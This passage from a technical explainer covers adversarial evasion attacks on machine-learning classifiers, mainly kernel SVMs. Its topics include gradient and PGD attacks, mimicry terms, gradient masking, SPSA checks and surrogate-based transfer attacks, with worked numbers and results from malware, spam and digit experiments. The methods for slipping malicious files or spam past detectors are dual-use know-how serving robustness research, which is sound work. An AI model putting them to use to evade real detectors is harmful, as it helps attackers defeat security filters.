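At the start, the two forces oppose each other. The input is slightly to the right of the malicious support vector, which pushes it further right, but the legitimate support vector pulls it left more strongly. The first step moves the input to the left of the malicious support vector, so both forces then point left. The input crosses the boundary on the fourth step.

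The table also shows why it helps to use only the gradient's direction. If the attacker instead multiplied the raw gradient by 0.3, the first step would cover only 0.04, and crossing the boundary would take eight steps.

With an ℓ2 budget of 2, the attack continues to (−0.4, 0) and (−0.7, 0). The seventh step reaches (−1, 0), which is 2.1 from the start, so projection moves the point back to (−0.9, 0), where g is −0.831. The next step ends at the same point after projection, so g stops falling and the attack ends.

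### The smallest change that works

The attack above uses its whole budget, although the label changes as soon as the score drops from 1.1 to just past 0. *AttackBench* (2024), a benchmark of gradient attacks, calls this a fixed-budget attack, and one that looks for the smallest successful change a minimum-norm attack. A fixed-budget attack changes the input more but produces an error with a wide safety margin, while a minimum-norm attack ends right at the boundary. A spammer who has only a rough copy of the filter would want the safety margin, because the real boundary may be somewhere else. A researcher who wants to know how close an input is to the boundary needs a minimum-norm attack. The influential 2014 attack on neural networks by Szegedy and colleagues also minimised the distance from the original image, as Mollard, Becker and Röhrbein (2026) recount in *Adversarial Evasion Attacks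 on Computer Vision using SHAP Values*.

A simple way to turn the first kind of attack into the second is to stop at the first crossing and search backwards. In the worked example, the boundary lies between the third point, at 0.2, and the fourth, at −0.1. Repeatedly halving that interval leads to 0, for a distance of 1.1. Here this is the true minimum because the path meets the boundary at a right angle, but a path usually meets a curved boundary somewhere other than its nearest point, so the distance it gives is only an upper limit on the smallest change.

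Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, argue that minimum-norm attacks should replace tests at a single budget. When they moved the ℓ2 budget away from the usual reference value, 17 neural-network defences for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, shifted by at least five places in the ranking. They also run several minimum-norm attacks on each input and keep the smallest change that any of them finds. This procedure is not specific to neural networks, and it would suit kernel SVMs well because their gradients take little computation.

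### How the norm shapes each step

The length of a step and its best direction both depend on the norm used to measure it. Suppose the gradient at some point is (0.8, −0.3, 0.1) and the attacker may take a step of size 0.1.

- In the ℓ2 norm, the best step is directly against the gradient: (−0.093, 0.035, −0.012). It lowers g by about 0.086.
- In the ℓ∞ norm, every feature can change by the full 0.1, and only the signs of the gradient matter. The best step is (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1), which lowers g by about 0.12.
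- In the ℓ1 norm, the features share the 0.1 between them. The attacker spends it all on the feature with the steepest slope, for a step of (−0.1, 0, 0), which lowers g by about 0.08.

Russu's version of the attack uses this difference. For ℓ1 budgets it changes one feature at a time, starting with the most promising, and for ℓ2 budgets it changes them all at once. It also replaces the fixed step size with a line search, which looks for the lowest value of g along the current direction. In the worked example, g keeps falling from (1.1, 0) to about (−1.2, 0), where it reaches −0.891, so a line search can get there in one move instead of computing a new gradient every 0.3 units.

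Russu's attack recomputes the gradient only when it finds no better point along the current direction. If g is curved, the attack also starts from several points to reduce the risk of ending in a poor local minimum.

### Whole numbers and one-way changes

When features take only whole values, as keyword counts do, the attacker considers the permitted neighbours of the current point, each reached by adding or removing one keyword. Trying every neighbour would require many evaluations of g, so Biggio and colleagues use the gradient to choose the feature with the steepest slope among those that can change in the right direction.

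Suppose that the gradient for three counts is (−0.4, 0.7, −0.1) and that counts can only increase. The second feature has the steepest slope, but its count would have to decrease to lower g, so the attacker adds one to the first count instead. A full unit can be a long step compared with the width of the kernel, so g may rise even though it sloped downward at the starting point. If it does, the attack rejects the change and tries the next feature. Russu handles whole numbers slightly differently, solving the continuous problem first and then comparing the result with the whole-number points around it.

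### Steering towards legitimate examples

Training constrains g only where there are training data. Elsewhere, g may be flat, or it may be negative only because no malicious example was nearby. An attacker with full access can exploit regions where g is negative, since only its sign matters. But an attacker who runs gradient descent on a surrogate can't rely on the real classifier agreeing with it there.

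Biggio and colleagues therefore add a term that rewards similarity to known legitimate examples:

minimise F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h).

The sum runs over n legitimate examples and estimates how densely they are packed around x. The bandwidth h controls how far each example's influence reaches, and λ sets the weight of the term, with λ = 0 giving the plain attack. Biggio and colleagues call the new term "mimicry", after attacks that disguise malicious network traffic as normal traffic. Its gradient has the same form as that of a kernel SVM, and every legitimate example pulls on the input, including those that are not support vectors.

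This extra pull can start an attack moving where g is flat. It also makes the path less direct, so the attacker may need a larger change to reach the same value of g. If only small changes are allowed, the attack may miss a nearby region that the classifier wrongly labels legitimate, because it is moving toward the legitimate data.

Their demonstration on handwritten digits shows both effects. They trained a linear SVM on 100 images to tell a "3" from a "7", then altered a "3" until the SVM labelled it "7". With λ = 0, g fell quickly, but the final image only weakly resembled a "7". With λ = 10, g fell more slowly, and the result looked like a mixture of the two digits. The attack with λ = 0 was the better choice for this SVM because it evaded the classifier easily.

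### Sign steps, PGD and AutoPGD

Later attacks on neural networks follow the same pattern of step and projection, and they work on kernel SVMs without modification. The simplest is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2015. It takes a single ℓ∞ step that uses the whole budget. For a malicious input to an SVM, this is

x = x⁰ − ε sign(∇g(x⁰)).

Against a linear SVM, no ℓ∞ attack can do better than the single step, because the gradient is the same everywhere. The single step can overshoot against a Gaussian SVM, however. In the worked example, a budget of 5 takes the input from 1.1 to −3.9, far beyond the legitimate support vector, and g at −3.9 is only −0.015. An attack with smaller steps could stop near −1.2, where g is −0.891. If the offset b were even slightly positive, the SVM would label the input at −3.9 malicious, but the input near −1.2 would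 still evade it easily.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and projects the point back within the budget after each one. It is similar to the 2013 algorithm, but usually raises a loss instead of lowering g and often starts from a random point within the budget. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes PGD as the most popular white-box attack at the time.

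An attack that tries to raise an SVM's hinge loss can't move from an input that is on the correct side of the boundary and beyond the margin, because the loss and its gradient are both zero there. The logistic loss has no flat part, and for two classes its gradient is a multiple of ∇g. Once the attacker rescales the step or takes its sign, raising the logistic loss is the same as lowering g for a malicious input.

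With more than two classes, the attacker needs to compare several decision functions. In a one-vs-rest scheme, the attacker can lower the difference between the correct class's score and the highest score of any other class. In a one-vs-one scheme, the vote count has no useful gradient because it stays constant until some pairwise SVM's output changes, so the attack has to work on the pairwise decision functions instead.

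Croce and Hein found that PGD depends heavily on its step size and often stops improving after a few iterations. Their replacement, AutoPGD, adjusts the step size itself and requires only the number of iterations:

- The first step size is 2ε, the full width of the permitted region.
- Each update combines 75% of the new projected step with 25% of the previous movement. This momentum keeps the early, very long steps from changing direction too abruptly.
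- At certain checkpoints, the attack considers halving its step size. In a run of 100 iterations, they come after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.
- It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. It also does so if it left the step size alone at the last checkpoint and has not improved on its best result since.
- After halving, it returns to the best point it has found and continues from there.

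The long early steps explore the permitted region, and the shorter later ones refine the best result. Croce and Hein compared AutoPGD with six versions of PGD on 43 neural networks trained to withstand ℓ∞ attacks. With the usual cross-entropy loss (the logistic loss for two classes), AutoPGD beat the best of the six on 32 of the networks. The average gain was modest, with AutoPGD leaving a robust accuracy of 54.0% and the best single version of PGD leaving 54.8%. AutoPGD's main advantage is that it doesn't need a step size tuned for each new model, which is useful for kernel SVMs because a suitable step depends on the width of the kernel.

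The PGD attack that Yadav and colleagues run alongside AutoPGD can move up to ten times the budget in its 100 steps, enough to cross the permitted region five times. It is therefore unlikely to fail for lack of steps, but it can still settle in a poor local minimum.

### The 2013 experiment on PDF malware

Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on their PDF malware detectors, which were set to a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. The attack could add up to 50 keywords to a file. The 500 malicious files came from a public collection and the 500 legitimate ones from the web. Each detector used the counts of about 100 keywords. The detectors were linear SVMs with several values of C, Gaussian SVMs with several values of γ, and neural networks with one hidden layer of varying size.

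With perfect knowledge and no mimicry term, the attack almost always evaded the linear SVMs after adding 5 to 10 keywords, whatever the value of C. It raised the keyword count with the most favourable weight until that count reached its cap of 100, then moved to another. The entire budget could therefore go to a single keyword whose count started below 50. The SVMs had looked accurate on ordinary files but failed under attack because they gave so much weight to individual features that an attacker could change.

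The Gaussian SVMs resisted the attack somewhat longer, and changing C from 1 to 0.1 or 100 made no significant difference to them. But gradient descent is a stronger test of a linear SVM, where it can find the best attack, than of a Gaussian SVM, where it can get stuck. The mimicry results suggest that it did get stuck. With the mimicry term at λ = 500, the attack evaded the same Gaussian SVM (γ = 1) significantly more often than without it, so at least part of that SVM's apparent resistance to the plain attack was a failure of the attack. The mimicry term made the attack less successful against linear SVMs because it turned the attack away from a direction that was already the best.

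The neural networks appeared much more robust than either kind of SVM until Biggio and colleagues added the mimicry term. The networks' output passes through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that levels off at 0 and 1. When a network confidently classifies a file as malicious, small changes to the counts hardly affect the output, so the plain attack stopped after a few iterations. The mimicry term gave the attack a direction to follow by pulling the file toward legitimate examples, and the success rate rose markedly.

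Biggio and colleagues also tested an attacker who didn't know the trained detector. This attacker used the detector's answers to label 100 files, a fifth as many as the detector had learned from, and trained a surrogate on them. For each detector, Biggio and colleagues trained five surrogates on different random samples and averaged the results. Without mimicry, these attacks succeeded only slightly less often than those with perfect knowledge. Using the true labels instead gave similar results, since the detectors classified almost all the files correctly.

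Mimicry was expected to be especially useful when the attacker used a surrogate. It was for the neural networks, but it brought no significant improvement for the Gaussian SVMs. This may be because the attacker could only add keywords, and some legitimate files may already have had lower counts than the malicious file, which would limit how closely the attack could imitate them. But the same limit applies to an attacker with perfect knowledge, so it can't be the whole explanation.

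The surrogate attacker had a considerable advantage because its 100 files came from the same collection as the detector's training data and were very similar to it. A real attacker might have to use files from elsewhere. The experiment is also small by current standards, and its features are simple counts. It still showed that a kernel SVM's curved boundary does not by itself prevent evasion, and that a detector's resistance to one version of gradient descent may disappear when the attacker changes the objective.

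## When the gradient misleads the attacker

The gradient describes how g changes right next to an input, but the decision boundary may be much further away. In the worked example with two support vectors, a narrower kernel is enough to send the attack the wrong way. Suppose γ rises from 0.5 to 5, which shrinks σ from 1 to 0.32, and everything else stays the same. The boundary is still the vertical line through the origin, 1.1 away from the malicious input at (1.1, 0). The legitimate support vector, 2.1 away from the input, now exerts a force of less than 0.00000001, while the malicious one pushes the input to the right with a force of 0.95. The gradient is therefore about (−0.95, 0), and an attacker who moves against it in steps of 0.3 gets further from the boundary with each step.

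| Step | Position | g | Length of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.1, 0) | 0.951 | 0.951 |
| 1 | (1.4, 0) | 0.449 | 1.797 |
| 2 | (1.7, 0) | 0.086 | 0.604 |
| 3 | (2.0, 0) | 0.007 | 0.067 |
| 4 | (2.3, 0) | 0.0002 | 0.003 |

However long the attack runs, g approaches zero but never changes sign. The attack still seems to be making progress because g falls at every step. If the input had started at (0.9, 0), just to the left of the malicious support vector, the same procedure would have crossed the boundary on the fourth step.

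In *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, Han and Rubinstein work out when this reversal happens. Take two opposing support vectors that lie on the same side of the input along some feature. Let d₁ and d₂ be their distances from the input along that feature, r₁ and r₂ their full distances, and α₁ and α₂ their weights. The gradient for that feature changes sign at

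γ = [ln(α₁d₁) − ln(α₂d₂)] / (r₁² − r₂²).

In the example this gives γ = 0.69, so the successful attack at γ = 0.5 was not far from failing.

### Tiny gradients and wrong directions

By the fourth step, the gradient is so short that multiplying it by a fixed number would hardly move the input. This is a separate problem, and rescaling the gradient to a fixed length easily solves it. With γ = 50 and an input at (0.5, 0), the gradient has a length of only 0.0002, but descent still leads towards the boundary. Multiplying the gradient by 0.3 would move the input by 0.00006, whereas steps with a fixed length of 0.3 cross the boundary on the second step. The 2013 algorithm by Biggio and colleagues rescales the gradient this way. Rescaling fails only if the kernel is so narrow that the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero.

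Rescaling the gradient does not help at (1.1, 0) with γ = 5, because the gradient is already long enough but following it leads away from the boundary. The attacker needs a different starting point or a different objective. Biggio and colleagues had warned that descent can end in a flat region where g is still positive, and their mimicry term is one remedy. Suppose the attacker subtracts 3 exp(−‖x − (−1, 0)‖²/4) from g to reward similarity to the legitimate support vector. This adds a leftward pull of 1.05, just enough to overcome the rightward push, and the attack then crosses the boundary.

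Both problems are examples of gradient masking, in which a classifier has no useful gradients for an attacker although adversarial examples exist nearby. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how common it was among defences for neural networks. They examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference that claimed to withstand attackers with full access. Seven relied on masking, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. They distinguish three causes:

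- Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, for example because the defence rounds its inputs or because of numerical errors.
- Stochastic gradients change from one evaluation to the next because the defence uses randomness.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long chains of computation.

A Gaussian SVM has none of these features by design, since its gradient is exact. But Athalye and colleagues also note that a model made entirely of differentiable operations can still have gradients that do not lead to the worst input, as happens in the example.

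### Narrow kernels on real data

Han and Rubinstein tested how often this happens. They used two sets of handwritten digits, MNIST and USPS, and Spambase, a set of 4,601 emails described by 57 features. For the two-class experiments on MNIST, they trained SVMs to separate pairs of digits, using the images of those digits from a subset of 10,000. They counted an attack as successful if the SVM misclassified the input within 30 steps. More steps would have raised the success rate, but a person checking the images would have noticed the changes.

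For the digits 3 and 4, the attack's success falls sharply as the kernel narrows, while accuracy on unaltered images barely changes. The last two columns give a predictor of that success.

| γ | Accuracy | Success, 3 to 4 | Success, 4 to 3 | Predictor, 3 to 4 | Predictor, 4 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.025 | 99.7% | 94.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
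| 0.035 | 99.6% | 76.0% | 98.1% | 96.7% | 99.2% |
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 53.4% | 82.5% | 61.7% | 79.7% |
| 0.125 | 99.5% | 14.8% | 11.8% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 5.3% | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The last row also uses a much smaller C (10 instead of 10,000), but Han and Rubinstein found that C had far less effect than γ. The attack always succeeded against linear SVMs.

The failures probably happened because the attack often moved in an unhelpful direction, not because tiny gradients kept it from moving far enough. Han and Rubinstein describe a step-size rule under which the most affected pixel changes by 5 to 10 grey levels on the first step and by more on each later one. Over 30 steps, the changes add up to at least 560 grey levels, more than twice the range from black to white.

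The attack's success rate falls less sharply in other settings. When Han and Rubinstein also limited the ℓ1 change to 39.2 and the change to any one pixel to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, the attack turned a 3 into a 4 in only 34.5% of cases even at γ = 0.01. The success rate fell to 18.8% at γ = 0.05 and 12.5% at γ = 0.125. On Spambase, the share of spam that the attack got past the SVM fell gradually, from 41.8% at γ = 0.2 to 13.3% at γ = 100.

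An attack on one SVM can also succeed far more often in one direction than in the other. At γ = 0.05, the attack turned every 1 into a 2 but only 17% of 2s into 1s. The offset b can produce this kind of asymmetry, because g approaches b far from all the support vectors. In the worked example with γ = 5, an offset of −0.01 would make g negative on the third step to the right, so the attack would succeed by moving away from all the support vectors, which it could never do with a positive offset.

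### Predicting when descent will fail

Han and Rubinstein suggest that one can predict the attack's success without running it. For every support vector of one class, they find the distance to the nearest support vector of the other class. Their predictor is the share of these distances that are at most 2/√γ. At that distance, a Gaussian kernel has fallen to exp(−4), or about 0.018, so support vectors further apart hardly affect the decision function near each other. If most of the distances are greater than 2/√γ, descent can get stuck in the gap between the classes.

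The predictor follows the success rate closely for the digits 3 and 4, but not in every case. On USPS at γ = 0.06, the predictor is 98.3% for turning a 1 into a 0, but the attack succeeded in only 8.0% of cases. It can also underestimate the attack's success, which is more dangerous. On MNIST at γ = 0.1, the predictor is 0.2% for turning a 5 into a 7, but the attack succeeded in 41.8% of cases.

More fundamentally, the predictor reflects how the attack behaves rather than where the boundary lies. In the worked example, the support vectors are 2 apart. The SVM counts as vulnerable at γ = 0.5, where 2/√γ is 2.83, and as secure at γ = 5, where it is 0.89. But the boundary is in the same place in both cases, and the smallest successful change is 1.1.

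### The gradient-quotient attack

Han and Rubinstein then showed that a different attack could succeed where plain descent had failed. It applies to SVMs with more than two classes under the one-vs-rest scheme. Let f₁ be the score of the current class and f₂ the score of the runner-up. Plain descent lowers f₁, but it may lower f₂ as well and never change their order. They argue that descending on the difference f₁ − f₂ can fail in the same way, because the difference can shrink without changing sign. Their attack instead lowers the quotient f₁/f₂. If f₂ is positive, each step moves in the direction

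−∇f₁ + (f₁/f₂)∇f₂.

The factor f₁/f₂ makes the attack work with narrow kernels. If f₁ is 0.9 and f₂ is 0.1, the gradient of the runner-up's score gets nine times the weight it would have in the difference. This weight grows as the runner-up falls further behind, which compensates for its weaker gradient.

On MNIST with all ten digits and γ = 0.5, plain descent succeeded on about 24% of images. The gradient-quotient attack succeeded on 100%, against five SVMs trained on different subsets of the data. It also succeeded every time at other values of γ from 0.01 to 10. The narrow kernel therefore offered no protection from this attack. The mean ℓ1 change was between 17.4 and 18.1, compared with 19.3 to 20.9 for the same attack on linear SVMs, so by this measure the Gaussian SVMs were slightly easier to evade.

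The attack did less well on USPS, where it succeeded on 71.2% of images, compared with 38.2% for plain descent. The runner-up's score, f₂, was always negative there, which makes the quotient a poor guide. If the current class's score, f₁, is 0.5 and f₂ is −0.5, the quotient is −1. Raising f₁ to 0.8 lowers the quotient to −1.6, although the current class now wins by more. Whenever f₂ is negative, descending on the quotient raises both scores. Han and Rubinstein had the same difficulty when they tried to turn other digits into a 0, whose score was always negative. They doubled the success rate by first turning the digit into a 6 and then into a 0.

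The quotient is useless with two classes. Their scores are −g and g, so the quotient is always −1 and its gradient is zero.

A two-class attacker could use a different quotient. The decision function is a total of malicious similarities minus a total of legitimate ones, with a positive offset included in the malicious total and a negative one in the legitimate total. Its sign depends on which total is greater, so the attacker can descend on the logarithm of the ratio of the malicious total to the legitimate one. For a Gaussian kernel without an offset, each step then follows the direction from a weighted average of the malicious support vectors to a weighted average of the legitimate ones, with the most weight on those closest to the input. In the worked example, this logarithm is 4γ times the horizontal coordinate. Its gradient always points straight away from the boundary, so descent crosses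 on the fourth step at any γ. This attack could still get stuck on real SVMs, which have many support vectors, but the failure of plain descent doesn't mean that an attacker with full access has no other options.

### Does a narrow kernel protect?

The multiclass results on MNIST show that those SVMs appeared secure because of the choice of attack, not because of the narrow kernel. The two-class results do not show whether the narrow kernel made those SVMs secure, because Han and Rubinstein did not run a stronger attack on them.

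Han and Rubinstein mostly limit their conclusion to robustness against gradient-descent attacks, but Yadav and colleagues cite the study without that qualification, as finding that a less smooth kernel substantially increases robustness. A narrower kernel may also move the boundary further from the data, which would be a real defence, but showing this requires attacks that do not fail for the reasons above.

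### Tests for gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masking:

- An attack with one step succeeds more often than one with many.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
- An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget doesn't increase the success rate.

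The SVM in the worked example shows at least two of these signs. Descent from (1.1, 0) fails even with an unlimited budget. Random sampling succeeds, because about 1 in 70 points within 1.2 of the input lies across the boundary. On images with hundreds of pixels, random points are much less likely to cross the boundary, so a failed random search is weak evidence that no adversarial example exists nearby.

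These signs are useful when they appear, but their absence doesn't rule out masking. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticizes researchers for treating the list as a sufficient test, particularly for defences that add random noise to a network. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives a much longer checklist and warns that a completely ineffective defence could pass all of it. It recommends asking why a model might defeat an attack, then designing an attack around that reason. For a narrow Gaussian kernel, the reason is that distant support vectors hardly affect the gradient, and some of the usual tests address this better than others.

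Running the same attack for longer does not help. In the worked example, doubling the number of steps only moves the input further right. Random restarts are more useful. If the attacker can move 1.2 in either direction along the horizontal axis, 46% of random starting points lie to the left of the malicious support vector, and descent from any of them succeeds. Ten restarts would all fail only 0.2% of the time. Researchers still use both tests on neural networks. *MemLoss* (2025), for example, found that more iterations and more restarts barely reduced its model's robust accuracy, and concluded that the model was free of gradient masking.

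Changing the loss lets an attacker avoid the flat part of the hinge loss. But with two classes, it cannot correct a wrong direction, because the new gradient is still parallel to the gradient of g. With more classes, different losses combine the scores in different ways, so the attacker has more gradient directions to choose from.

Another test is to compute adversarial examples on one model and try them on another. A sensible source for a narrow-kernel SVM is a wide-kernel SVM trained on the same data. In the worked example, the attack on the SVM with γ = 0.5 reaches (−0.1, 0) after four steps, and the SVM with γ = 5 also misclassifies that point. Transfer worked about two times in three between the digit SVMs that Han and Rubinstein trained on different images. But a failed transfer is little evidence of the target's robustness. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against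 Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) tested a defence that cleans up images before a neural network classifies them. Its accuracy was 75% against transferred examples and 0% when they attacked the whole system directly.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* also recommends attacks that use only the predicted label. Some of these start from an input already in the wrong class and work back towards the original. They don't use the slope of g, so a flat or misleading g doesn't affect them. An attacker with full access to a kernel SVM can start from the model's support vectors of the other class, most of which are on the correct side of the boundary. In the example, a straight line from (1.1, 0) to (−1, 0) crosses the boundary at the nearest point.

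### SPSA

The most common check for masking estimates the slope from the classifier's outputs instead of calculating it. Uesato and colleagues used simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), a method from 1992. The attacker draws a random vector Δ in which every entry is +1 or −1, changes all the features at once by αΔ and by −αΔ, and compares the loss L at the two points. After m such draws, the estimated gradient is

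v = (1/m) Σⱼ Δⱼ [L(x + αΔⱼ) − L(x − αΔⱼ)] / 2α.

The attacker then takes a step and projects the point back within the budget, as in PGD.

Suppose the true gradient is (0.8, −0.3, 0.1). With Δ = (1, 1, −1), the slope along Δ is 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.4, so the estimate is (0.4, 0.4, −0.4). With Δ = (1, −1, 1), the slope is 1.2 and the estimate is (1.2, −1.2, 1.2). The two estimates average to (0.8, −0.4, 0.4), which is closer to the true gradient than either one. Averaging over every possible Δ gives the exact gradient.

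Finite differences take more computation than calculating the gradient directly, but they can be more useful to the attacker because α doesn't have to be tiny. Take the function sin(x) + 0.02 sin(1000x), a large wave with a small, fast ripple on it. Near zero, the large wave has a slope of about 1, but the ripple's slope swings between −20 and 20, so the gradient often has the wrong sign. If the attacker compares the function's values 0.05 to either side of a point there, the ripple changes the measured slope by at most 0.4, so the sign is right.

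SPSA showed that several defences were weaker than they had seemed. PixelDefend, which adjusts images to resemble the training data before classifying them, had 75% accuracy against the strongest attack in its original evaluation. SPSA reduced this to about 10%. An adversarially trained network was much more robust, with 47% accuracy under PGD and 51% under SPSA. Uesato and colleagues found that SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images.

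### The 2026 checks on kernel machines

Yadav and colleagues ran SPSA on their kernel machines and compared it with PGD. The table gives robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters).

| Classifier | Data | PGD | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian SVM | FashionMNIST | 50.7% | 77.3% |
| Gaussian SVM | KMNIST | 83.0% | 90.1% |
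| Laplacian SVM | FashionMNIST | 69.1% | 82.9% |
| Laplacian SVM | KMNIST | 82.9% | 88.3% |
| Laplacian kernel ridge regression | KMNIST | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| Gaussian kernel logistic regression | FashionMNIST | 72.3% | 78.5% |
| Gaussian random features | FashionMNIST | 42.9% | 49.2% |
| Laplacian random features | KMNIST | 84.6% | 30.1% |

SPSA was a weaker attack than PGD on every full kernel machine they tested, so they concluded that none of these masks its gradients. The exception was the Laplacian random-feature classifier, which at a budget of 20/255 had 81.1% accuracy under PGD but only 8.6% under SPSA, less than the 10% expected from guessing.

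A random-feature classifier is a faster approximation to a kernel machine. It replaces the kernel with random waves, 50,000 in this case, and learns a weight for each. The kernel determines the distribution of the waves' frequencies, which is normal for a Gaussian kernel and Cauchy for a Laplacian kernel. The Cauchy distribution has heavy tails, so some of its frequencies are extremely high. On images of 784 pixels, about 1 in 100 of the Laplacian kernel's frequencies is at least 80 times as high as a typical frequency for a Gaussian kernel with the same σ.

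These fast waves act like the ripple in the example above. Each can change the score only slightly, but its slope grows with its frequency, so a few of them can dominate the gradient. Yadav and colleagues suggest that PGD recovers from the occasional bad gradient with Gaussian features but much less often with Laplacian ones, and that SPSA avoids the problem by comparing points a small distance apart. They expect the same masking with other heavy-tailed distributions, though they say they have not fully characterized it. The full Laplacian kernel has no such ripples, only a sharp point at each training example, which is consistent with it not showing this kind of masking.

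The checks are less reassuring about the failure that Han and Rubinstein found. For every budget of 1/255 or more, Yadav and colleagues set α to 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step. That is large enough to average out very fast ripples, but g in the worked example is smooth over that distance, so SPSA would give the same wrong direction as the gradient. SPSA would have to compare points more than 1.1 from the input to detect that g becomes negative on the left.

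SPSA was also a weak attack here, averaging only 16 random vectors per step, or 32 for kernel logistic regression. With 16 vectors and 784 pixels, its estimate typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.14 with the true gradient, which helps explain why SPSA trailed PGD by 27 percentage points on the Gaussian SVM for FashionMNIST. SPSA's failure to beat PGD is therefore only limited evidence that the gradients are sound, although a win by such a weak attack would clearly show that something is wrong with them.

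For the SVMs, a better sign is that PGD succeeds on almost every image once the budget is large enough. At a budget of 55/255, robust accuracy under PGD was below 1% for both the Gaussian and the Laplacian SVM on both datasets. PGD may still miss adversarial examples at smaller budgets, but it doesn't fail on a large share of the images at every budget.

Gaussian kernel logistic regression is a more doubtful case, since it kept 73.4% accuracy on KMNIST at 40/255. Yadav and colleagues chose its length scale from values between 0.5 and 4, which correspond to γ between 2 and 0.03. On digit images of the same size, Han and Rubinstein saw plain gradient descent go from fairly reliable to almost useless over much of that range. The classifier may really be that robust, and extending the test to a budget of 0.5 could help settle the question. With that budget, an attacker can turn every image the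 same grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. If accuracy under PGD were still high, the attack would be failing.

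## Attacks without access to the classifier

Attacking an SVM by gradient descent requires its support vectors and weights, which the designer has but a spammer usually doesn't. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (Acharya, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) groups the alternatives by the information the attacker uses. A transfer attack prepares an adversarial example on a surrogate model and then tries it on the target. A score-based attack, such as SPSA, sends inputs to the target and uses the scores it returns. A label-only attack uses only the predicted classes.

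### Building a surrogate

A transfer attack has five steps:

1. Collect inputs similar to the target's training data.
2. Label them with the target's answers or, if the target doesn't accept queries, with their true classes.
3. Train a surrogate on the labelled inputs.
4. Attack the surrogate, using full access to it.
5. Submit the resulting adversarial example to the target.

The surrogate can be a different type of classifier from the target, and the attacker may not need to query the target at all. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) never query their targets in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* and still find most of them easy to attack. Goodfellow (2018) points out in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that such an attacker relies partly on luck, and that training the surrogate to mimic the target raises the success rate.

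Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, show how to train such a surrogate with little data. They start with 100 images of handwritten digits, label them using the target, and train a first surrogate. They then make a new image from each old one by shifting every pixel by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, in a direction given by the surrogate's gradient. They label the new images using the target and train the surrogate again. Each round doubles the data, so three rounds take 800 queries and six take 6,400. Adding only 400 randomly chosen images per round after the third reduces the total for six rounds to 2,000. Reversing the direction of the shifts every few rounds also helps.

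The table shows the share of test images to which the surrogate and target assigned the same label after about 3,600 queries with both refinements. The SVM is linear.

| Target | Neural network surrogate | Logistic regression surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 82.9% | 67.9% |
| Logistic regression | 83.3% | 78.9% |
| Linear SVM | 77.2% | 79.2% |
| Decision tree | 48.6% | 41.9% |
| Nearest neighbour | 82.5% | 70.9% |

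SVMs made poor surrogates in this experiment. They matched 80% of another SVM's answers but only 12% of the neural network's or the logistic regression's, barely above the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. Papernot and colleagues used a different rule to generate the new images for SVM surrogates, which may explain the poor results, because Demontis and colleagues later got good results from SVM surrogates trained on ordinary images.

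Papernot and colleagues also attacked classifiers that Amazon and Google had trained for them on the same digits. With logistic regression surrogates and 800 queries, they got Amazon's classifier to mislabel 96.2% of the altered images and Google's to mislabel 88.9%. Amazon's turned out to be a logistic regression too, which made it easy to attack with that surrogate. Lowd and Meek's attacker needed thousands of queries to prepare a single email, whereas these 800 queries were enough to train a surrogate that worked for 10,000 images. However, each pixel could change by 0.3, almost ten times the limit of 8/255 that is common today, while Lowd and Meek tried to change as few words as possible.

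### Going past the surrogate's boundary

The surrogate's boundary never exactly matches the target's. Suppose the surrogate is the SVM from the worked example with γ = 0.5, whose boundary is the vertical line through 0, and the target's boundary is the vertical line through −0.25. A minimum-norm attack from (1.1, 0) stops just to the left of 0, where the target still labels the input malicious. An attack that uses its full budget of 2 reaches −0.9 and evades both models. Demontis and colleagues therefore have their attacker maximize the surrogate's confidence in the wrong label, which requires a larger change to the input.

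To measure how much this matters, Han and Rubinstein trained five Gaussian SVMs (γ = 0.5, C = 10) on separate sets of 10,000 MNIST digits and used each as the surrogate for the other four. They modified every test image 15 times with the gradient-quotient attack. Once the surrogate's prediction changes, the two leading classes swap places in the quotient, and descent would push the image back toward the boundary. They reversed the sign at that point so that the image kept moving away.

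The attack succeeded in 65.0% to 72.4% of cases, depending on the pair of SVMs, with an average of 67%. It fooled the target before the surrogate in only about 9% of cases. An attacker who stopped at the surrogate's boundary would therefore have missed many of the other successes, though perhaps not all, because some images may have fooled both SVMs at the same step.

Two features of the experiment favour the attacker. Han and Rubinstein count an attack as successful if the target misclassifies the image at any of the 15 steps, but a real attacker would have to submit up to 15 versions of an image to find one that works. The changes are also easy to see, since the largest single-pixel changes add up to at least 200 of the 255 grey levels over the 15 steps.

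### Transfer between different classifiers

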